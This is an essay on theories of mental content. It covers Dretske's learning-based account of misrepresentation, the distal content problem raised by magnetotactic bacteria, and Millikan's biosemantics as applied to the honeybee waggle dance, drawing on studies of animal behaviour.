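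Ludwig's point about timing seems correct. It is a serious problem for Dretske's attempt to show that beliefs explain what we do, but less of a problem for his theory of content, because someone could accept that C's content does not explain the connection and still hold that C has its content because of how the connection arose.

### Marbles in the dish

When Richardson's cat Zoey was a kitten, she got food whenever she happened to check her dish after hearing someone pour food into it. A brain state that registered this sound came to make her run to the dish. If the sound of someone pouring marbles later produces the same state, Zoey misrepresents what she hears, because the state has the function of indicating the sound of food and there is no such sound. Before her training, the state did not have this function, so it could not have misrepresented anything.

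On this account, Zoey's training must give the state the function of indicating the sound of food, not the function of indicating the sound of either food or marbles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two objections that Jerry Fodor raised in 1984 against Dretske's earlier version of this idea. One is that there is no principled way to say when training ends. Children use a word both correctly and incorrectly for a long time before they settle on the right use, and they may never entirely stop learning. If errors are possible only after training, it is unclear when they become possible.

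Fodor's other objection would apply even if training ended on a definite day. If marbles fool Zoey the day after, they would have fooled her the day before too. So we could just as well say that she learned to detect *food sounds or marble sounds*, and that she is right about the marbles. A teacher could rule this out by saying which sound the lesson was about, but then the content would depend on the teacher's intentions, which also have content.

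Rupert's reading of Dretske gives a partial answer. He imagines someone with a state that is triggered by cows and sometimes by horses. When a cow triggers it and the person fetches a milking stool, things go well, which strengthens the connection between the state and fetching the stool. When a horse triggers it, fetching the stool does no good. The state therefore acquires the function of indicating cows, even though horses still set it off. No teacher has to intend this result. In Zoey's case, it is enough that the dish sometimes holds food and sometimes marbles.

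But this answer does not fit well with Dretske's definition of indication. C indicates F only if the probability of F given C is 1, so a state that sometimes occurs in response to horses indicates *cow or horse*, not *cow*. Indicating cows therefore cannot be why the state came to control behaviour. If we keep the strict definition, C must never occur without F during training, at least while conditions remain the same, so errors can occur only after training. Slater (1990), in *Naturalizing Semantics*, concludes that Dretske's appeal to learning does not secure the possibility of misrepresentation.

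Dretske allows indication to depend on local conditions, so he can say that there were no marbles around during Zoey's training. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, shows why this does not always help. Monarch butterflies taste foul, and birds that have eaten them learn to avoid them. In Stich's example, viceroy butterflies are harmless but look the same to the birds. At one end of a region there are many viceroys, so the birds' internal state indicates *monarch or viceroy*. At the other end there are none, so it indicates *monarch*. Viceroys gradually become rarer in between, and there seems to be no principled point at which what the state indicates changes. If a bird in the middle avoids a rare viceroy, the account does not determine whether it has made a mistake.

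### Food on 80 trials out of 100

Some accounts of Dretske do not use the strict definition. Lockery and Stich require only a strong correlation between C and F. Ludwig notes that Dretske's book was not explicit on this point, but that Dretske later confirmed he meant a probability of 1. The choice of definition matters when rewards are unreliable.

Suppose an experimenter trains a rat with a tone instead of a light, using 100 trials with a tone and 100 without. Pressing the lever would bring food on 80 of the tone trials and 10 of the silent ones. At first, C occurs on every tone trial and on no others, so the probability of a tone given C is 1 and the probability of food given C is 0.8. On the strict reading, C indicates the tone but not food. On the probabilistic reading, C indicates both, because it also raises the probability of food from 0.45 (90 trials out of 200) to 0.8.

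Now suppose that a squeaky hinge also causes C on five of the silent trials, none of which has food available. C now occurs 105 times, and the probabilities change as follows.

| Condition | Probability on any trial | Probability given C | Does C strictly indicate it? | Does C make it more likely? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | 0.50 | 0.95 | No | Yes |
| Tone or squeak | 0.525 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
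| Food available | 0.45 | 0.76 | No | Yes |
| Squeak | 0.025 | 0.048 | No | Yes |

On the strict reading, five squeaks are enough to mean that C does not indicate the tone. If C gets its content from what it indicates, the best candidate is *tone or squeak*, and the rat is right when it hears a squeak. On the probabilistic reading, C can indicate the tone even though it sometimes occurs without one, so training can include occurrences that would count as errors once C has its function. But C then also indicates squeaks, because it nearly doubles their probability, so the theory has to rely almost entirely on function to determine C's content.

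The example also shows that training does not always favour the most reliable detector. Suppose the rat has another state, D, that occurs on only ten of the trials with food and never occurs without food. D strictly indicates food, but a rat that relied on D would get only ten meals. A rat that relies on C gets 80 meals for 105 presses, which is much better if pressing takes little effort. Training would probably connect C to the lever even though D is the better indicator. So it is misleading to say that C gains control because it indicates food, at least if "indicates" is read strictly. Whether C gains control depends on how much the animal gains by acting on it, which depends partly on how bad false alarms and missed meals are.

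### Which condition is the function about?

Even without squeaks and unreliable rewards, C indicates many things. In Stich's version of the rat's box, the experimenter closes one switch to turn on the light and another to connect the lever to the food dispenser. C therefore indicates that the light is on, that each switch is closed, that pressing the lever will bring a piece of Rat Chow, that pressing it will bring food, and even that the city's power supply is working. Stich agrees that C does not have the function of indicating the state of the power supply, but he sees no way to choose among several of the other candidates, and he complains that Dretske never analyses the notion of function that is supposed to settle the choice.

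The same thing happens outside the laboratory. Stich describes a dog, Fido, whose owner, Clyde, beats him when drunk. A drunk Clyde fumbles with the lock, and Fido has learned to hide in the basement when he hears this. Fido's internal state indicates the sound, the fumbling, Clyde's drunkenness and his bad mood, and it indicates that Fido will get a beating if he doesn't hide. If a sober Clyde fumbles with the lock because his hands are cold, Fido's state is true on some of these readings and false on others. Richardson argues that a better analysis of functions can solve Stich's problem, but Dretske's book does not contain one.

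Dretske's own answer is that the content of C is the indicated condition that explains why C came to cause M. Lockery and Stich apply this to the bird that avoids monarchs. It avoids them because the ones it has eaten tasted foul, so its state should represent only foul-tasting monarchs, and not the occasional one that lacks the poison. By the same reasoning, if a rat gets food on only some of its trials, C represents only the flashes of light that come with food. Lockery and Stich find this hard to believe, since the rat keeps pressing when the other flashes bring nothing, and nothing in the rat distinguishes the two kinds of flash in advance.

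They argue that the alternative is worse. If C represents all the flashes because the rat cannot tell them apart, then the bird's state must represent viceroys as well as monarchs for the same reason. C would then represent everything that triggers it, and the bird would never make a mistake.

The first option may be less strange than they suggest. Ramsey's condition for the chicken was also closer to *bad to eat* than to the name of any kind of caterpillar, and a bird that avoids a harmless monarch misses a meal. But this option also makes the rat's C false on every trial with a light but no food, even if the rat's eyes and brain are working perfectly. We would not usually say that a gambler who bets on a horse with an 80 per cent chance of winning was mistaken about the odds just because the horse lost. C might represent the chance of food instead of the food itself, but then one unrewarded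 press would not make it false.

Lockery and Stich suspect that animal psychologists may not need the notion of misrepresentation. Psychologists can explain why a bird avoids viceroys by saying that its internal state responds to both monarchs and viceroys, that some butterflies of this appearance tasted foul, and that the bird's nervous system connects such states to avoidance. This explanation doesn't settle whether the bird is wrong about the viceroy. Dretske needs to settle that question because he wants the same account to cover human beliefs, and a person who believes that an insect is a monarch does not merely believe that it is a monarch or a viceroy.

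### Can the animal detect its own errors?

Bickhard raises a different objection in *Interaction and Representation*. Even if Dretske's account is right about when C is false, only an outside observer could use it to detect the error. The observer can see that the light is off and knows how the rat learned to press the lever. The rat cannot compare C with the light, because its only access to the light is through states like C, and it cannot inspect its own learning history. Bickhard concludes that on such an account C is not a representation for the rat. He adds that animals can learn from errors only if they can detect them.

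Bickhard's alternative starts with what an animal is ready to do. The animal has an internal indication that an action is possible and will lead to a certain internal state. For the rat, the action might be pressing the lever and the state the one that food produces. This indication presupposes that, in the rat's environment, pressing the lever will lead to that state, although nothing in the rat has to represent the lever or the dispenser. If the rat presses the lever and does not end up in that state, something the indication presupposed was false, and this failure can change what the rat does next.

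Dretske's rat can respond to failure too. If pressing stops bringing food, the rat gradually stops pressing, which psychologists call extinction. If it keeps pressing when the hinge squeaks and never gets food for it, the rat may eventually learn to press only after tones. It has then corrected errors of the kind that Dretske's account recognises, without knowing anything about its own history.

However, the rat also stops pressing if the dispenser breaks. If C represents the tone, C was correct every time the tone sounded, so there was no misrepresentation to correct. In both cases, the rat's nervous system registers a press that brings no food. Relearning therefore answers Bickhard only in part. It shows that the rat can detect a failed action, but the failure shows that C was false only if C's content is something like *pressing will bring food*. Even with that content, the action might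 have failed for another reason, such as the rat's paw slipping.

Learning to avoid things raises a further difficulty, because an animal that stays away from something harmless doesn't find out that it is harmless. Ramsey's chicken could go on avoiding safe caterpillars for the rest of its life. Bickhard requires only that the animal could in principle detect the error, and a hungry enough chicken might try one of the caterpillars.

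## The magnetic bacterium: which link in the causal chain is represented

Dretske's rat had to learn to press the lever when the light came on, but some bacteria have a detector, produced by natural selection, that guides their movements without learning. Richard Blakemore, who described these bacteria in 1975, noticed under his microscope that they kept swimming north. Strange Horizons reports that when he brought a magnet near the microscope, hundreds of cells swerved away from it together. Each cell contains tiny magnetic crystals, called magnetosomes, that turn it like a compass needle. In the northern hemisphere the Earth's magnetic field slopes downward toward the north, so a cell that follows the field north also swims down, away from the oxygen-rich water at the surface.

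Dretske used these bacteria in his 1986 paper "Misrepresentation", where he was looking for a very simple natural mistake. The bacteria in his example can live only where there is no oxygen. If a bar magnet held nearby reverses the field around them, they swim up into the oxygen and die. Dretske also considered moving a bacterium from the southern hemisphere to the North Atlantic. In the south the field slopes the other way, so southern bacteria have reversed magnetosomes and swim south to go down. In the North Atlantic, swimming south along the field would take such a bacterium up to the surface.

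In both cases the bacterium dies because of the way its magnetosomes point. Whether they misrepresented anything depends on what they represent.

### Three candidates

The magnetosomes might represent the direction of the magnetic field around the cell, a geomagnetic direction (north for a northern bacterium, south for a southern one), or the direction of oxygen-poor water. Each candidate implies a different answer about which of the two deaths, if either, involves misrepresentation.

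| What the magnetosomes represent | Bar magnet reverses the field | Southern bacterium in the North Atlantic |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the surrounding field | Correct | Correct |
| Geomagnetic north or south | Error | Correct |
| Direction of oxygen-poor water | Error | Error |

Cummins points out in *Covariance III*, his chapter on Dretske, that if the magnetosomes represent only the surrounding field, even a bar magnet cannot make them misrepresent it. They could misrepresent it only if they lost their magnetism or something stopped them from turning. Cummins sees a general threat here, because we might be able to treat any supposed misrepresentation as a correct representation of something nearer to the detector.

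A fuel gauge that reads full when the tank is full of water is wrong, because its maker intended it to show the amount of fuel. Magnetosomes have no maker, so on Dretske's theory their function has to come from natural selection.

### Why natural selection does not choose

Dretske held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Applied to the bacteria, the theory runs into trouble as follows.

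1. Magnetosomes helped ancestral bacteria survive by pointing toward oxygen-poor water.
2. Selection therefore favoured magnetosomes for indicating where such water was.
3. They indicated this by pointing along the magnetic field.
4. So selection also favoured them for indicating the direction of the field.

The magnetosomes then have both functions, and the theory gives us no reason to prefer one. This is the problem of distal content. Oxygen-poor water is the distal condition because it is further from the detector, and the surrounding magnetic field is the proximal one.

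The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same problem arises for human vision, so it would remain even if bacteria do not represent anything, as many people would happily accept. Someone who sees a chair across the room represents a solid object at a distance, which is why she tries to walk over and sit on it. Her visual system can respond to the chair only by responding to the light it reflects and the pattern this light makes on her retinas. If evolution selected the system for responding to objects such as chairs, it also selected the system for responding to those patterns.

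In *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, Garson separates this problem from the question of which property of an object a signal represents. We might agree that a toad's signal is about a worm but disagree about whether it represents the worm as food or as something small and moving. The frog case is about this second question.

The chair causes the person's perception of it, but according to the lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, oxygen does not cause the magnetosomes to point where they do. The Earth's field would slope down toward the north even if the mud were full of oxygen. The field points toward oxygen-poor water because of how oxygen is distributed in ponds and seas. Dretske's theory can allow for this, since he did not require a state to be an effect of what it indicates. The crude causal theory can't, because the water is not among the causes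 of the magnetosomes' direction.

### A second detector

Dretske considered a bacterium that also has a temperature sensor, which helps it find the same water because surface water is usually warmer than deep water. An internal state R changes the bacterium's direction, and either the magnetosomes or the sensor can trigger R without the other. R therefore does not indicate anything about the field or a change in temperature. It does indicate the direction of oxygen-poor water, so that seems to be the only thing left for R to represent.

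But there is another candidate. Let S1 be the magnetic cause of R, S2 the change in temperature, and F the presence of oxygen-poor water in the direction the bacterium takes. Suppose R occurs 100 times, 60 times because of S1 alone and 40 times because of S2 alone, and that F holds every time. Then:

- P(S1 | R) = 0.6
- P(S2 | R) = 0.4
- P(F | R) = 1
- P(S1 or S2 | R) = 1

On Dretske's strict definition, R indicates F, but it also indicates *S1 or S2*. Selection for indicating F was again selection for indicating the proximal condition, which is now a disjunction. If R represents the disjunction, a bar magnet still causes no error, because it brings about S1. A third detector would only add S3 to the disjunction.

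### Learning new signs

Dretske's solution was to require learning. Garson illustrates it with an imaginary kangaroo rat that can recognise a rattlesnake by sight or by sound and later learns to recognise one by smell. The smell then triggers the same state as the sight and the sound. The rat could learn any number of further signs, so there is no fixed list of proximal causes for the state to represent. Dretske argued that if the state has the same function throughout the rat's life, that function must be to indicate snakes. He concluded that a creature can definitely represent a distal condition only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it, with no set limit, which the bacteria presumably can't do.

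Barry Loewer objected in 1987 that the rat learns only a finite number of signs before it dies, perhaps the sight, sound and smell of snakes, and that the state might have represented the complete list of those signs all along. Loewer suggested that Dretske could appeal to all the signs the rat could have learned, but he was not sure this would succeed. One difficulty is that the rat could probably also have learned to react the same way to smells unrelated to snakes. To exclude those smells, Dretske would have to count only the signs of snakes, and he would then be assuming the content he wanted to explain.

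Garson defends a version of Dretske's solution that does not depend on when the rat dies. He argues that content should follow function. A mechanism shared by the whole species has the function of producing the state in response to whatever stimuli the animal's learning has linked to it, not to one particular list of sights, sounds and smells. On his view, such a list is therefore never the state's content, even for one rat at one moment.

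This is a good answer to Loewer, but it seems to allow a different proximal content. If the mechanism's function is to respond to whatever stimuli learning has recruited, perhaps the state represents *a stimulus that learning has recruited*. This single condition stays the same as the rat learns. A rat that hears a recording of a rattlesnake would then not be mistaken. Garson could reply that learning recruits these stimuli because reacting to them helps the rat deal with snakes. But he would then be appealing to the benefits of the reaction, as use-based theories do.

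Cummins raises a different objection, that functions play no role in Dretske's argument. Dretske excludes each proximal cause because the state would sometimes occur without it even in the best conditions, which is a point about correlation. The argument also does not help with the disjunction problem. If both mice and shrews trigger someone's MOUSE signal, her ability to learn new signs of mice does not show that the signal's content excludes shrews.

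The learning requirement also seems to rule out errors in innate perception. The rabbits in the earlier example inherit neurons that fire when dogs are near. Suppose these neurons also fire at a dog-shaped bush, and learning cannot change what sets them off. On the 1986 account, we cannot say that a rabbit that freezes in front of the bush has made a mistake. By 1988 Dretske had apparently dropped learning as a requirement for content in general, though he kept it for the kind of content that explains behaviour. He then needed another explanation of how innate perception could be about distal things.

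Perceptual constancy might help determine which link is represented. As a tennis ball flies toward us, its image on the retina grows, but we see the ball as staying roughly the same size. *Hearing eardrums, a problem for informational semantics?* recounts how Dretske's earlier work used such cases to argue that experience represents the properties of objects and not the stimulation of the retina. Peter Schulte has since built a solution on constancy that does not require learning. A state that tracks the ball's real size occurs with many different retinal images, so it does not represent any particular one. It might still represent the whole list of images (this one or that one, and so on), so Schulte adds that a perceptual state represents its least disjunctive normal cause. Garson thinks this gives the right result but objects that it is ad hoc, because nothing else in the theory explains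 why less disjunctive contents should be preferred. The newer version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls it controversial whether learning would solve the problem.

### Why swimming down helped

Use-based theorists look instead at why the bacteria's response to their magnetosomes helped their ancestors. Swimming along a magnetic field helped only when it led to water with less oxygen. On this view, the magnetosomes represent the direction of oxygen-poor water, so the bacterium near the magnet and the one in the North Atlantic are both in error, whether or not they can learn. The magnetosomes need not have been perfectly reliable in the past, as long as they pointed the right way often enough to make following them worthwhile. Millikan has developed this view in most detail, and the honeybee's dance illustrates it more fully.

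The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that this approach might include proximal conditions as well. A frog benefits from catching a fly, but it can catch the fly only if light from the fly reaches its eyes. Similarly, ancestral bacteria reached oxygen-poor water only because the magnetic field pointed toward it. Perhaps, then, the magnetosomes represent *oxygen-poor water in that direction and a magnetic field that points there*. Millikan's defenders can exclude background conditions such as gravity, because those conditions were the same whatever the signal. That reason doesn't exclude the field, because the magnetosomes' direction varied with it.

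Even if the worry is justified, both deaths still involve errors. Neither bacterium was heading for oxygen-poor water, and adding a condition to a content that is already unsatisfied cannot make it satisfied. The extra condition would make a difference in stranger cases. Suppose a magnet happens to lead a bacterium sideways into a pocket of oxygen-poor water. The magnetosomes are correct if they represent only the direction of such water, but wrong if they also represent the Earth's field as pointing there, even though the bacterium is safe.

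A use-based theorist can also reply that the magnetic field explains why the bacterium swam the way it did, but not why swimming that way helped. If the bacterium had gone the same way for some other reason, the oxygen-poor water would have done it just as much good. On Papineau's formula, a signal represents the condition that ensures that the behaviour achieves its end, and once the behaviour has occurred, only the oxygen level affects whether it does. This reply seems right, but it assumes that the way a signal arises plays no part in determining its content. Not every theorist who appeals to functions accepts this. Millikan's later work puts more emphasis on the signal's producer, and Karen Neander's solution, discussed in connection with the frog, starts from the producer.

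### Real magnetic bacteria

Dretske's bacteria are simpler than real ones. *South-Seeking Magnetic Bacteria* (Kirschvink, 1980), published six years before Dretske's paper, described magnetic bacteria that live between mud and water, where there is a little oxygen. When something stirs up the mud and exposes them to oxygen-rich water, they swim rapidly north. So the amount of oxygen affects whether the cell sets off, and the magnetic field gives it a direction. Oxygen also does not kill the cells at once, since biologists test which way a cell swims by watching it in a drop of water exposed to the air.

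For bacteria like these, *less oxygen that way* is a better candidate for the content. A bar magnet could still mislead them. If a magnet reverses the field around a cell that is already in water with too much oxygen, the cell will swim up into water with even more. The cell's sensitivity to oxygen does not give it the second route that Dretske imagined, because the cell detects how much oxygen is around it, not which way is down.

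It is more doubtful whether the magnetosomes represent anything. Kirschvink describes the crystals as aligning the cell passively. The field turns the whole cell, and no part of the cell has to respond to a signal from the magnetosomes. This makes it hard to identify the producer and consumer that Millikan's theory requires. The state that registers too much oxygen and sets the cell swimming is probably a better example of an internal signal.

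Biologists also used to think that more than 99 per cent of northern-hemisphere magnetic bacteria with a preferred direction swam north when they met too much oxygen. Simmons and two colleagues (2006) reported in *South-Seeking Magnetotactic Bacteria in the Northern Hemisphere* that many bacteria in Salt Pond, Massachusetts, swam south instead. In July 2004 they found a dense population of an unusual bacterium that forms short chains of round cells, which they called the barbell. Over 90 per cent of the barbells swam south in the laboratory test. They lived just below the boundary where the oxygen ran out, in the same water as bacteria that swam north.

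The following summer, Simmons and her colleagues compared the direction of swimming with the chemistry of the water. South-seekers averaged 12 per cent of the magnetic bacteria in the more oxidising water and 1.3 per cent in the more reducing water, though the proportions varied widely between samples. If the barbells swam south in the pond as they did in the laboratory, they would leave the water that suits them. The team therefore suggested that the bacteria may behave differently in the pond, where they rarely if ever meet as much oxygen as in a drop exposed to the air. The team concluded that biologists needed a new explanation of how magnetosomes help bacteria.

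The problem of distal content arises for any detector that tracks one condition by tracking another, as human vision does, so it does not depend on this biology. The use-based answer still works for a bacterium whose ancestors survived because their magnetosomes led them down to water with less oxygen. Barbells native to Salt Pond can also swim south, so an observer there might well have taken Dretske's southern bacterium for a native. But the 2006 findings did not show how the barbell's magnetosomes had helped its ancestors, so a use-based theorist cannot tell whether a barbell that swims south is making a mistake.

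## The honeybee dance: content fixed by what the receiver needs

It is hard to find any part of a magnetic bacterium that acts on a signal from its magnetosomes, but in the honeybee's dance the producer and the consumer of the signal are different animals, and biologists can watch both. A forager that has found good food returns to the dark hive and dances on the vertical comb. Other bees follow her movements and fly out to look for the food. Karl von Frisch decoded the dance. It became one of Ruth Millikan's main examples for the theory of content she set out in her 1984 book *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* and condensed in a 1989 paper, "Biosemantics".

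### Reading a dance

The dancer makes a waggle run, walking straight forward while shaking her abdomen, then circles back to where she started and does it again. The angle of the run from vertical equals the angle between the food and the sun, so a run straight up the comb means that the food is in the direction of the sun, and a run straight down means that it is in the opposite direction (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2023, *A Method for Studying Social Signal Learning of the Waggle Dance*). A longer run means that the food is farther away.

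Suppose a bee's waggle run points 40 degrees to the right of vertical while the sun is at a compass bearing of 150 degrees. Counting angles to the right as positive, we get:

bearing of food = bearing of sun + angle of dance = 150° + 40° = 190°

The food is therefore slightly west of due south. Suppose also that the run lasts half a second, which in this colony corresponds to 400 metres (an invented figure). If we change the dance or the time of day, the content changes as follows.

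| Waggle run | Bearing of the sun | Where the food should be |
|---|---|---|
| 40° right, 0.5 seconds | 150° | 190°, 400 metres |
| 60° right, 0.5 seconds | 150° | 210°, 400 metres |
| 40° left, 0.5 seconds | 150° | 110°, 400 metres |
| 40° right, 1 second | 150° | 190°, more than 400 metres |
| 40° right, 0.5 seconds | 165° | 205°, 400 metres |

The movement in the last row is the same as in the first, but the sun has moved, so the dance means a different place. The fourth row gives no exact distance because waggle duration does not increase with distance at a constant rate, as *Honey bees communicate distance via non-linear waggle duration functions* reports.

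### Millikan's theory

Millikan calls functions that come from a history of selection "proper functions". Following dances led bees' ancestors to food, so leading bees to food is a proper function of the mechanisms that make them follow dances.

She also writes "Normal" with a capital N for the conditions we have to mention to explain how something performed its proper function on the past occasions when it did so. These conditions need not be usual. Millikan's *Explanation in Biopsychology* gives the example of little fish, which usually get eaten by bigger fish. This is not Normal for them, because being eaten is not how their ancestors managed to reproduce.

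We can find the content of a dance in four steps.

1. Identify the consumers, which are the bees that follow the dance.
2. Ask what selection favoured their response for. They fly out, and the flight gets them food.
3. Consider only the past flights that contributed to this selection, and ignore the ones that failed.
4. Ask how the dance had to correspond to the world for those flights to succeed as they did. There had to be food at the place that the angle and duration of the dance corresponded to.

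A mapping rule pairs each possible signal with a condition in this way. In general, then:

*The content of a signal is the condition that must correspond to it, under the mapping rule, if the consumers' response is to succeed in the way that explains why selection favoured such consumers.*

Like Ramsey's account of the chicken, this account makes content a condition for success, but the success has to come about in a particular way. If a follower misses the flowers the dance indicated and happens on others, she gets food without the help of the correspondence between dances and flower locations that made following dances worthwhile.

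### Dances that no bee has performed before

Perhaps no bee has ever danced at exactly 84 degrees from vertical. Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, uses this case to show why Millikan's theory needs a rule rather than just a list of past dances and what they meant. Millikan's 1984 definition requires that changes to the signal correspond one-to-one to changes in the condition it represents. If we rotate a dance 20 degrees clockwise, the direction where food must be for the dance to be true also rotates 20 degrees clockwise. The rule therefore gives the 84-degree dance a content the first time a bee performs it. If there is no food in that direction, the dance is false, even though no earlier dance at that angle was ever true. In this respect the new dance is like the chameleon's new shade of brown.

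A one-to-one correspondence that preserves relations in this way is called an isomorphism. Millikan sometimes treats isomorphism as the basic relation in representation, with functions added to explain error. Shea argues that functions alone determine content, because isomorphisms are too easy to find. We could, for example, pair each dance to the right of vertical with food the same angle to the left of the sun. Clockwise rotations of the dance would then correspond to anticlockwise rotations of the food's direction, and the pairing would be just as systematic. But this rule doesn't give the dance's content, because followers of such a dance fly to the right of the sun, and their ancestors found food by doing so. Shea's argument seems right, but it isn't an objection to Millikan's account of the dance, since she can appeal to the same facts about followers.

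### A feeder that moves

A scout drinks from a feeder 400 metres from the hive at a bearing of 190 degrees. After she leaves, an experimenter carries the feeder round to a bearing of 230 degrees. With the sun still at 150 degrees, the scout dances 40 degrees to the right of vertical, and a follower flies to the old spot and finds nothing.

On Millikan's theory, the dance means that there is food for the followers at 190 degrees, so it is false. It doesn't mean only that the scout found food there, because followers have never benefited from food that was gone by the time they arrived. The scout's eyes, memory and dancing all worked as they should. If some flowers had happened to open at the old spot, the dance would have been true, although the scout knew nothing about them. If the follower had got lost and come across the feeder at 230 degrees, she would have got her food, but the dance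 would still have been false.

Millikan's theory also does not require dances to be reliable. Suppose that flowers dry up so quickly that only three dances in ten lead followers to food, while bees that search without a dance find food one time in ten. Following a dance would still triple a bee's chances, so selection could favour it. These dances would not indicate food on Dretske's strict definition, because the probability of food given the dance is only 0.3. On Millikan's theory they would keep their content, and seven in ten would be false. *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan 1995) makes the same point about the eyeblink reflex, which may go off uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye.

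### Where the followers fly

Millikan's account depends on how the bees that follow a dance use it. Von Frisch concluded that they use it to fly to the food. *The flight paths of honeybees recruited by the waggle dance* (Riley, Greggers and colleagues, 2005) reports harmonic radar recordings of the flights of these bees, known as recruits.

*Waggle-dance-recruited honeybees expect landscape structures* (Wang, Mach and colleagues, 2025) reports a later radar experiment. The researchers trained five to eight bees to visit a feeder north of the hive, on a route that followed a gravel road. They released some of the recruits at the hive, some beside a similar road elsewhere, and some at the edge of a meadow. They counted how many began with a vector flight, the fairly straight first stage in which a recruit relies mostly on the dance. All 21 recruits released at the hive did so, compared with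 19 of the 24 released by the other road and 12 of the 21 released by the meadow. Only the difference between the hive and the meadow was statistically significant. The recruits released by the other road also searched mostly along roads. The team concluded that recruits use the dance together with their own memory of the landscape, and expect to see the features that the dancer passed.

None of the recruits landed at the feeder, including those released at the hive. The feeder had no scent or coloured marker, so they had little to help them find it once they were close. The dances they had followed were still true, because there was food where the dances placed it. On Millikan's theory, a true signal does not guarantee success, since other Normal conditions can fail. Flowers usually have a scent, and followers usually start from the hive. A recruit that an experimenter has carried to a meadow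 can respond to a true dance just as her ancestors did and still end up in the wrong place.

Dances are also less precise than the calculation above suggests. In *Honeybees express foodward flight vectors after a detour* (2025), Hadjitofi, Messerich and colleagues caught bees leaving the hive and made them fly through a two-metre tunnel, which in most trials pointed away from the food. When they came out, experienced foragers and new recruits both tended to turn towards where the food should be. The average direction was right, but individual bees scattered widely around it. Our dance may therefore not mean food at exactly 190 degrees. Followers search when they arrive, and their ancestors' flights could succeed as long as the food was close enough to find, so food at 195 degrees might also make the dance true. Millikan's theory allows for this, but it does not give an exact point at which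 a dance becomes false.

### Six metres that feel like hundreds

A bee estimates how far she has flown partly from optic flow, the movement of the scenery across her eyes. In *Landmark knowledge overrides optic flow in honeybee waggle dance distance estimation*, Hadjitofi and colleagues explain that when a bee flies six metres through a narrow tunnel with patterned walls, the scenery passes so quickly that she dances as if she had flown several hundred metres. In one experiment, researchers moved a hive to unfamiliar surroundings and put a feeder at the end of a six-metre tunnel. Marked bees performed 298 waggle dances and only two round dances, which bees use for food close to the hive. But bees that know the local landmarks can overcome the illusion, according to the paper.

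If a dance means *food several hundred metres away*, dances caused by the illusion are false. But followers also use optic flow to judge how far they have flown, so the dance may instead mean *food in this direction after this much optic flow*. A follower who flew through the same tunnel would then find the food where the dance indicated.

As with oxygen-poor water and the magnetic field, Millikan can say that the food explains why past flights helped, while optic flow explains only how followers reached it. But this doesn't settle whether the dance specifies the place by distance or by optic flow. Dancers and followers usually flew over the same ground, so "400 metres away" and "as far as this much optic flow takes you" would have picked out the same place on nearly every successful flight.

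### Bees without experienced dancers

A young bee normally follows older dancers before she first dances. In *Social signal learning of the waggle dance in honey bees* (2023), Dong, Lin and colleagues tested whether this matters. They set up five colonies in which all the workers were one day old, and five with workers of all ages. They trained bees from each colony to visit a feeder 150 metres away, then recorded the bees' first dances at about nine or ten days old and the same bees' dances 20 days later.

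The researchers measured how much the angle varied across six waggle runs of the same dance. *Honeybees waggle to communicate* (Milius, 2023) reports that even in the mixed colonies, the most different runs could be slightly more than 30 degrees apart. Some bees that had never followed a dance had gaps of more than 50 degrees, and one had a gap of more than 60. Twenty days later, these bees were about as consistent as normal bees. They might have improved by following other dancers, by practicing or just by getting older.

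But the untaught bees never corrected their distances. They made about five waggles per run where normal bees made about 3.5, as if the feeder were farther away. At first they took longer to fly home, so they may have experienced more optic flow. When they were older they flew home faster, but their dances still overstated the distance.

On Millikan's theory, whether these bees' dances were false depends on how their followers used them. If the followers read the long runs by the usual rule for their species, they would fly past the feeder, and the dances would be false. If they had learned that long runs from their sisters meant nearer food, the colony would have its own mapping rule, and the dances could be true. The experiment measured the dances but not where the followers flew, so it does not show which happened. Followers may be able to adjust to an unfamiliar code. Asian honeybees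 make longer waggle runs than European ones, yet *East Learns from West* reports that in a mixed colony, Asian bees could use European dances to find food. Social learning is one possible explanation.

### Describing and directing at once

Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out that the same list of groceries can be a shopping list or an inventory. If it doesn't match what is in the bag, the shopper bought the wrong things in the first case, and the list is wrong in the second. Millikan calls representations like the shopping list directive and those like the inventory descriptive, and argues that some representations are both. She named these pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

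Millikan's simplest example is a hen's call to her chicks when she finds food. Its function is to bring the chicks to the food, so it directs them to come and eat. The call can benefit them in this way only if food is there, so it also describes food as being there. The call leads straight to the action, so the chicks don't have to form a belief about the food, combine it with a desire to eat and work out what to do. She therefore thinks such signals are more primitive than pure descriptions, which are useless to an animal that cannot combine them with its goals.

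On this view, our dance both describes food as being at 190 degrees and directs followers to go there. When the feeder has been moved, the description is false, but the follower still carries out the instruction. If there is food at 190 degrees and a follower stays home, the description is true, but she does not carry out the instruction.

Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, objects that if simple signals have both descriptive and directive content, theories like Millikan's imply that all representations do. This would undermine Millikan's claim that pushmi-pullyu representations are especially primitive. The implication might hold because even a purely descriptive signal helps its consumers only by affecting what they do, and we could treat that effect as what the signal directs them to do.

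Millikan's example of a belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet suggests an answer. The belief might lead someone to fetch the umbrella, or to conclude that Susan has returned it. These uses all require the umbrella to be in the closet, but the belief doesn't have the function of producing any single action. A bee's dance has one standard use, which is to send followers to the food. The difference seems real, though perhaps one of degree, since an animal's signal could have two or three standard uses.

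### Producers and consumers inside one animal

Millikan applies the same theory to perceptions and beliefs, whose producers and consumers are usually different parts of one animal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she sometimes seems instead to treat the producer and consumer as the same system before and after the signal occurs.

Suppose an animal has a detector that responds to the approach of winter and makes the animal grow a thicker coat. If someone keeps the animal indoors, the detector may stay off as winter comes. Staying off is also a signal, and the mechanism that controls the coat responds to it by leaving the coat thin. In the past, this response helped the animal only when winter was not yet coming. The signal therefore means that winter is not coming, which is false. The detector may be working perfectly, but it evolved outdoors, so we can explain the mistake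 in the same way as that of the scout whose feeder moved.

The bee may also have inner signals of this kind. Millikan mentions evidence that bees have something like an inner map of their surroundings, and that following a dance makes a bee mark the food's location on it. If the bee only uses this mark to fly to the food, then the mark, like the dance, both describes and directs. It is also false under the same conditions as the dance, so if the feeder has moved, the follower's mark is false before she leaves the hive.

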